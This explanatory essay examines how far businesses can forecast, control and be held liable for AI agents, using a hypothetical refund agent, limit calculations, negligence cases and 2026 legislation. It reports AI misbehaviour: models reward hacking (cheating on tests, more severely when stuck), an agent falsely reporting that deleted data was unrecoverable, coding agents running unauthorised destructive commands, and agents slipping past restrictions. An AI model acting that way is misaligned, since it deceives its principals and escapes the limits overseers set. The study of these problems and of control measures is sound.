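Chance limits how good any such forecast can be. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of its tasks on average, but over five runs, it solved 37.4% of the tasks in some runs and not in others. Someone who forecast 34.4% for every task would have an average squared error of 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. Someone who knew the exact chance of success on each task would still have an error of about 0.09, because they couldn't predict which runs would succeed. Better knowledge of the tasks could therefore remove about three fifths of the error, but developers would have to make the agent more consistent to remove the rest.

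### How often current models cheat

Average success rates don't show how an agent succeeds. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched a public tracker on December 1 that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the models' reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios.

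| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A shop choosing between the models at the two ends of this table can safely expect Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat more often on similar tasks. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is harder to interpret. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for nearly all of Anthropic's 4.1%. The risk to the shop would then depend on how closely its work resembles that scenario.

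To estimate how many times its agent will cheat, the shop also needs to know how often the agent has the chance. If the agent could look successful without doing the work on one request in 100, it would have 10,000 such chances a year. It would cheat about 80 times at a rate of 0.8%, and 6,280 times at 62.8%. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, warns that agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work, so even a small rate leads to frequent dishonesty.

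*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios and found that their behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, which ranged from "Please win at all costs" to "Please don't cheat". Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists evidence that models may also cheat more severely when they are stuck, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests. If so, a cheating rate measured on easier work will be too low if the shop gives its agent targets that it can't reach honestly.

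Measured rates of cheating also depend on how well testers detect it. AISI uses a model to check its test records for cheating, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, says its figures are what its current tool detected, not absolute claims about any model.

A low rate of cheating doesn't imply that a model is safe in other ways, and the company that made a model is a poor guide to its safety. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, but a different Google model came last on cheating. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

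These rates are for models in Gray Swan's scaffold, but the shop uses an agent with its own instructions, tools and permissions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that a claim about reliability should apply only to one deployment for a limited time. A new model version, an added tool or wider access can invalidate the claim. By that standard, the tracker can help the shop choose which models to try, but the shop still has to test the agent it builds.

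### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

If models keep improving, the problems these measurements show might go away without separate attention to reliability. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, has no failures to anticipate, and is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 100% confidence.

The arithmetic partly supports the optimistic view. If an agent's average success rate is $A$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2A-1)^2$. At a success rate of 80%, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Gray Swan's results also fit this view, since some of the most capable models cheated least, but the reason could be deliberate training against cheating rather than general ability.

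Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeded would also be reliable, but point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Employers likewise give better agents harder work. An agent that succeeds on 99% of refunds may soon be reconciling accounts with an 80% success rate, from which one can again tell little about its consistency.

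A high success rate may also depend on conditions that don't last. Robustness tests show that an agent can do very well on tasks as originally worded and much worse when they are reworded. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of twelve models as tools for automating assessment in medical education, ran each model three times. Several made no mistakes when they finished the job, but failed to finish it in at least one run. Someone who saw only one successful run would have ranked such a model among the best.

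As an agent's success rate rises, its remaining mistakes become harder to find through random checks. If the refund agent handled 99.9% of its million cases a year correctly, it would still make 1,000 mistakes, and staff who checked 10,000 cases at random would find about ten of them. If it were right only 90% of the time, the same checks would find about 1,000. As mistakes become rarer, staff depend more on some signal of which cases to check, but on open-ended tasks, the ability to provide that signal has improved less than the other abilities measured.

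## Control and responsibility without full foresight

The shop can't foresee which refunds its agent will get wrong, and its staff won't find every mistake afterwards. It still has to decide whether to let the agent pay refunds, and somebody has to answer for the bad ones. A sceptic might argue that handing over the work means giving up control:

1. To control an outcome, a principal has to choose the actions that produce it.
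2. When an agent takes the actions, the principal can choose them only by knowing in advance what the agent will do.
3. The principal can't know this.
4. The principal therefore doesn't control the outcome.

The first premise is stricter than the usual meaning of control. A parent who fences a garden controls where a toddler can go without choosing the toddler's steps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an AI system, which also concerns limits rather than prediction. The second premise is false, and a thermostat is a counterexample. The third is true of an agent's exact actions, although principals can often forecast rates and sometimes outcomes.

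### Feedback in place of forecasts

A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C without a weather forecast. It uses feedback, turning the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, whether a cold front or an open window caused the change. A fuse uses a fixed limit instead, shutting off the current when it gets too high, whatever caused the surge.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, proves that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A thermostat does that with one switch, and nothing inside it represents why the room is cold. The theorem is therefore more modest than the paper's title, which seems to support the sceptic.

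Feedback corrects an error only after it has happened, so its value depends on how much damage occurs in the meantime. For a fault in the refund agent, the damage is roughly

$$\text{loss} = r\,v\,(d+s)\,(1-q)$$

Here $r$ is the number of wrongful refunds a day, $v$ is their average size, $d$ is the number of days before anyone notices them, $s$ is the number of days it then takes to stop them, and $q$ is the share of the money the shop gets back. Feedback works well when errors are visible (small $d$), build up slowly compared with the time it takes to react (small $r$ and $s$), and can be reversed ($q$ close to 1).

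Suppose an update makes the agent pay 500 wrongful $40 refunds a day. If the staff notice after one day, need another day to stop the refunds, and recover half the money, the shop loses $20,000. If they take 72 days to notice instead, the shop loses $730,000.

An agent's errors can go unnoticed for more than two months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a founder of a security company, cites Anthropic's statement that a made-up tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. Errors can be hard to see because the agent's own report may be wrong, as it was when Replit's agent said that deleted data could not be recovered. The principal can also miss errors by measuring the wrong thing, just as a shop that counts only complaints will miss the customers who gave up.

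Agents can also fail quickly, because software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks on it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

Many of an agent's actions are hard to undo. A cold room can be reheated, but an agent that sends a customer list to a stranger can't take it back. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* mentions coding agents that ran unauthorised destructive commands on live data. Noticing such a command quickly doesn't help unless someone has kept a copy of the data. People who want undeserved refunds will also adapt to whatever the shop checks, whereas the weather doesn't react to the thermostat.

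Feedback therefore works well for frequent, small mistakes but poorly for a single disastrous act, because the damage is done before anyone can measure it. To guard against such an act, the shop needs something more like a fuse, a preset limit that automatically stops the action before it does serious harm.

### The principal-agent problem

People had trouble controlling those who act for them long before AI. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. An agent is anyone who works on behalf of someone else, the principal, such as an employee, a lawyer or a company director. The problem arises because the two may want different things and the agent knows more than the principal. The principal may be unable to see how carefully the agent works (hidden action), or the agent may know something relevant from the start, such as its own competence (hidden information).

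Pay can help with both. Suppose the shop employs a clerk who has no costly errors on 95% of days when she works carefully and on 75% when she doesn't. Care takes effort, which she would accept for an extra $15 a day. The shop can't watch her, but it can offer a bonus $B$ for each day without costly errors. Care raises her chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, so it is worth her while if

$$(0.95 - 0.75)\,B \ge 15$$

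or when the bonus is at least $75. She then has a reason to be careful even when nobody is looking.

Hidden information is a problem when only the applicants know whether they are careful by nature. The shop can let each choose between a flat $150 a day and $70 plus a $100 bonus for each day without costly errors. A careful clerk expects $165 a day from the second offer and takes it, while a careless one expects $145 and takes the flat wage, so the shop can tell from their choices who is careful. The threat of dismissal adds to the pressure, since a clerk who loses her job loses future wages and perhaps a good reference.

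None of these methods works directly on an AI agent. It has no use for a bonus and gains nothing by avoiding effort. Its choice between two contracts would reveal nothing, since it loses nothing by choosing badly. The shop can switch to another model, but this doesn't punish the agent as dismissal punishes an employee. Even if a threat of replacement did change a model's behaviour, nobody could predict in which direction.

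A model's closest equivalent to a wage is the reward it gets in training. The developer sets that reward, usually long before the shop signs up, and models learn to earn it in ways nobody wanted. Economists know this problem from human jobs. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for work an employer can measure draw effort away from work it can't. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever isn't on the test.

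The shop can monitor the agent more closely than it could a clerk, because the scaffold can record everything the agent reads and does, though someone still has to read the record. But the shop can't see what training has disposed the agent to do, and the developer may not be able to either. Since the shop can't give the agent a reason to share its goals, it has to rely mainly on limiting what the agent can do.

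### What limits secure and what they cost

Some limits require hardly any knowledge of how an agent will behave. The table lists four general kinds, as the shop might use them.

| Means | Example | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower authority | The agent can pay refunds but can't change prices | Rules out some kinds of harm altogether | People have to do the excluded work |
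| Reversible actions | Refunds leave the bank the next morning | Time to cancel a mistake | Customers wait for their money |
| Human approval | Staff confirm refunds above $100 | A second judgment before money moves | Staff time and delay |
| Gradual widening | The agent starts with a few hundred requests | Few failures while evidence is thin | Months of smaller savings |

Narrowing an agent's authority requires the least foresight, because an agent that can't change prices won't do so for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of. But it is difficult to make the authority narrow enough. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that permission to use a tool doesn't authorise every use of it: a purchasing agent might be authorised to compare offers but not to place an order. If the same tool does both, only written instructions keep the agent from ordering,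 and instructions make an action less likely but don't rule it out.

Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Holding refunds overnight gives staff until morning, which is long enough to spot a sudden jump in the total but probably not a single refund to the wrong person. Some actions can't be delayed. A customer whose fridge has started leaking wants an answer immediately, and once the reply has gone out, the shop can correct it but not withdraw it.

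### A cap and a budget

Suppose the shop's payment system allows one refund per request and refuses any refund above $100. This limits the loss on each request, but the total could still be large because the agent handles 2,700 requests a day and could pay $100 on every one. A daily budget limits the total as well. Once the budget is spent, the payment system stops until someone restarts it.

| Limit | Most it can pay on one refund | Most in a day | Most in a year |
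|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | $100 | $270,000 | About $100 million |
| $100,000 per day | $100,000 | $100,000 | $36.5 million |
| Both | $100 | $100,000 | $36.5 million |

The daily budget alone limits a single loss and the total, but one mistake could use up the whole day's money, so the shop would want the cap too. The yearly figures are far above any likely loss, because most of the money goes to customers who deserve it and the staff would surely notice a disaster within the year. If they always notice within two days, one fault can make the agent misspend at most $200,000. The shop can work out this limit without knowing what the fault will be.

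The size of the budget matters. If the agent grants 80% of requests and the average refund is $40, refunds cost $86,400 on an ordinary day. An agent that approved everything would try to pay $108,000 and reach the budget before the day ended, which would also alert the staff. But if requests rose by half after Christmas, legitimate refunds would come to $129,600, and nearly a quarter of that money would be delayed. A budget of $200,000 would avoid those delays, but an agent that approved everything would never reach it.

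Neither limit prevents harm outside the payment system. The agent could still refuse honest customers, reveal an address or promise someone $5,000 in an email. To reduce this harm, a shop would have to restrict what the agent can read and write, and each restriction makes the agent less useful for answering customers.

### Why not approve everything?

A person could check each action before it happens. In the simplest case, the refund agent looks up the order, pays the refund and replies. If each of these three actions takes 40 seconds to check, a day's 2,700 cases take 90 hours, which is more than eleven people can do in a working day. If staff would need four minutes to handle a case themselves, the agent saves only half their time. Checking faster would save more, but at five seconds per action they would barely be reading.

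Checking an action properly takes most of the work of choosing it. To know whether a refund is right, a person has to read the email, look at the order and remember the policy, and by then she could have paid the refund herself. Approval also assumes that the person can foresee the action's effects, which is easy for a $40 refund but may be very hard for a coding agent's four-hundredth command. People are also poor at catching rare errors in a stream of good work, and if the error rate is 1%, a checker who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time.

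Approval is more useful when limited to a few actions that are large or hard to undo. If 5% of refunds exceed $100, reviewing each for two minutes takes four and a half hours a day, a part-time job for one person. People outside the organisation sometimes review an agent's actions without being asked, like the reviewer who refused the malicious code during AISI's tests, but principals should not rely on this.

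### Widening slowly

In spring 2026, the security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to deploy agents incrementally, and called for explicit accountability and human oversight, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*. The rule of three shows why gradual use helps: after $n$ cases without a failure, the next $m$ should bring no more than about

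$$m \times \frac{3}{n}$$

failures. A shop that has seen 300 clean cases and moves to 3,000 should expect at most about 30 wrongful refunds, or $1,200. If it went straight to a million, the figure would be 10,000. As long as every stage is clean and ten times the size of the last, the limit stays at about 30 per stage.

Giving an agent more cases in stages works only if staff check every case at each stage, the mix of requests stays the same and the provider doesn't replace the model. After a major update, the shop would have to go back to a small number of cases. This approach also doesn't protect against a catastrophic first failure, so a shop should give an agent more cases before giving it more authority.

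The sceptic's argument therefore fails as a general claim, but part of it is right. The shop can control how much its agent can lose and, with good feedback, can roughly control the error rate, but it can't ensure that the next customer gets the right decision. In its guidance on AI incidents, Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly starts from the premise that incidents are inevitable and asks how well an organisation can observe and contain them.

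### What negligence law requires people to foresee

If some harm is bound to happen, somebody has to bear it. In countries whose law derives from English law, a person who suffers harm can usually claim compensation by showing negligence, meaning that someone owed them reasonable care and caused the harm by not taking it. The harm must also have been foreseeable, so a company might try to avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did.

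Courts require a defendant to have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but not its exact course. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. While two boys were playing there, a lamp fell into the hole and exploded, and one of them was severely burned. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but a child might obviously burn himself on a paraffin lamp, and Britain's highest court held that this was enough for liability.

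By that standard, a shop that gave its agent the customer list and an email account could hardly call a leak unforeseeable, even if no one could explain why the agent did it. But much depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as something different, and the worker lost.

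Reasonable care doesn't require exact predictions either. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a daily budget would cost the shop $2,000 a year in delays and staff time, and without one there is a 5% chance each year of a $100,000 runaway. The expected loss is $5,000, so the shop should set the budget. It needs a rough probability for this, but no idea of how the runaway would start.

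Negligence law still leaves some victims without compensation, because an agent can do harm even when the developer and the shop both took reasonable care. Carelessness can also be hard to prove. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce.

### Liability without fault

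Under strict liability, a person has to pay for certain harms even if they took every reasonable precaution. The traditional example is someone who keeps a tiger. If it escapes and bites a neighbour, the keeper has to pay, even if the cage was strong and the tiger got out in a strange way.

Suppose a careful developer's agent still causes one loss of $10,000 in every 100,000 jobs. Negligence law leaves that loss with the victims, while strict liability shifts it to the developer, who will probably add the average loss of ten cents per job to the price. The developer then has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, and customers have a reason not to use the agent for jobs worth less than the expected harm.

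There are also serious objections to always holding the developer liable. The developer may not be best placed to prevent the harm. If the shop gives its agent needless access to the whole bank account, this rule removes the shop's reason to be careful. If a small developer can't pay, the rule doesn't compensate the victim and deters little. Developers also can't easily charge for benefits to people other than their customers, so making them fully liable for every harm could discourage some worthwhile uses.

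### The responsibility gap

Compensation doesn't settle who is to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be to blame for what a learning machine does. A manufacturer is normally responsible for how a machine works, and an operator for using it against the instructions, but each must have some control over the machine. When a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, Matthias held, neither can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

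One reply is that people remain responsible for deciding to use something they know is unpredictable. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame them for choosing to drive. This reply is convincing when the person had a fair idea of the danger. It would have been harsh to blame a developer in 2024 whose model praised Nazis after training on insecure code, because nobody yet knew this could happen, but a developer who repeats that training today has less of an excuse.

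*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes between blame for a harm, the duty to explain one's conduct to those affected or to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. A company can owe an explanation and better safeguards even if nobody there deserves blame. John Danaher (2016) thinks a responsibility gap would remain, because people who have suffered serious harm often want someone to punish, and an insurance payment won't satisfy them.

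Some critics suspect that AI companies benefit from talk of a responsibility gap. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous when a harm is spectacular, and as a tool that someone misused when the harm is ordinary. She calls this "responsibility laundering". The same article cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that companies should also be held responsible for unintended harm, including harm during testing.

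Matthias's argument also depends on much the same premise as the sceptic's, that control requires prediction. A company that could have set a daily budget and didn't had enough control to be at fault, even if it couldn't have predicted any individual refund. This leaves a narrower responsibility gap, for harm that happened despite sensible limits and was of a kind no one could have foreseen.

### Courts and legislators

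A small Canadian case shows that an agent's unpredictability may not help the business that uses it very much. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction after the trip, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, among other things, that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said.

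In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide the case. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply directly to an AI agent that handled refunds and promised a customer too much.

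The shop may then be unable to pass the cost on. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

The European Union applies strict liability to defective products, and Directive 2024/2853 expressly extends it to software. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume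 the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer wrongly denied $40 would gain nothing from it. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. Foreseeability therefore still matters in part, but the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this manufacturer expected. The EU had planned a second directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the year's incidents with agents.

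In the United States, no federal law deals specifically with harm caused by AI agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. But the main law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted without orders. Law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that possibly nobody would be liable.

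On October 16, 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies define a control incident as agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. (The official term is "SI control incident", because the government now calls AI "super intelligence".) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" excludes actions an attacker directed. If the refund agent obeyed instructions a fraudster had hidden in an email, that would not count. If the agent emptied the account while trying to settle a complaint, that probably would.

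Under this definition, an action can be a control incident even if everyone expected it, and a surprising action is not one if it stays within the limits. Under the practices, organisations should also expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. According to National Law Review, courts are likely to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent slipping past its restrictions, because the government had published a warning about it.

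Several bills in Congress would go further. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy sets a standard close to negligence. Developers would be liable if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would impose strict liability, according to Stanciuc, making developers answer for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Under the draft, if the refund agent broke into a courier's computers to check on a parcel, the courier could probably claim from the developer, even if the developer had been careful.

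The SAFE AI Act, proposed by two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, is broader. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The sponsors released a draft text on December 2. The Act is not yet law and would leave states free to adopt stronger protections.
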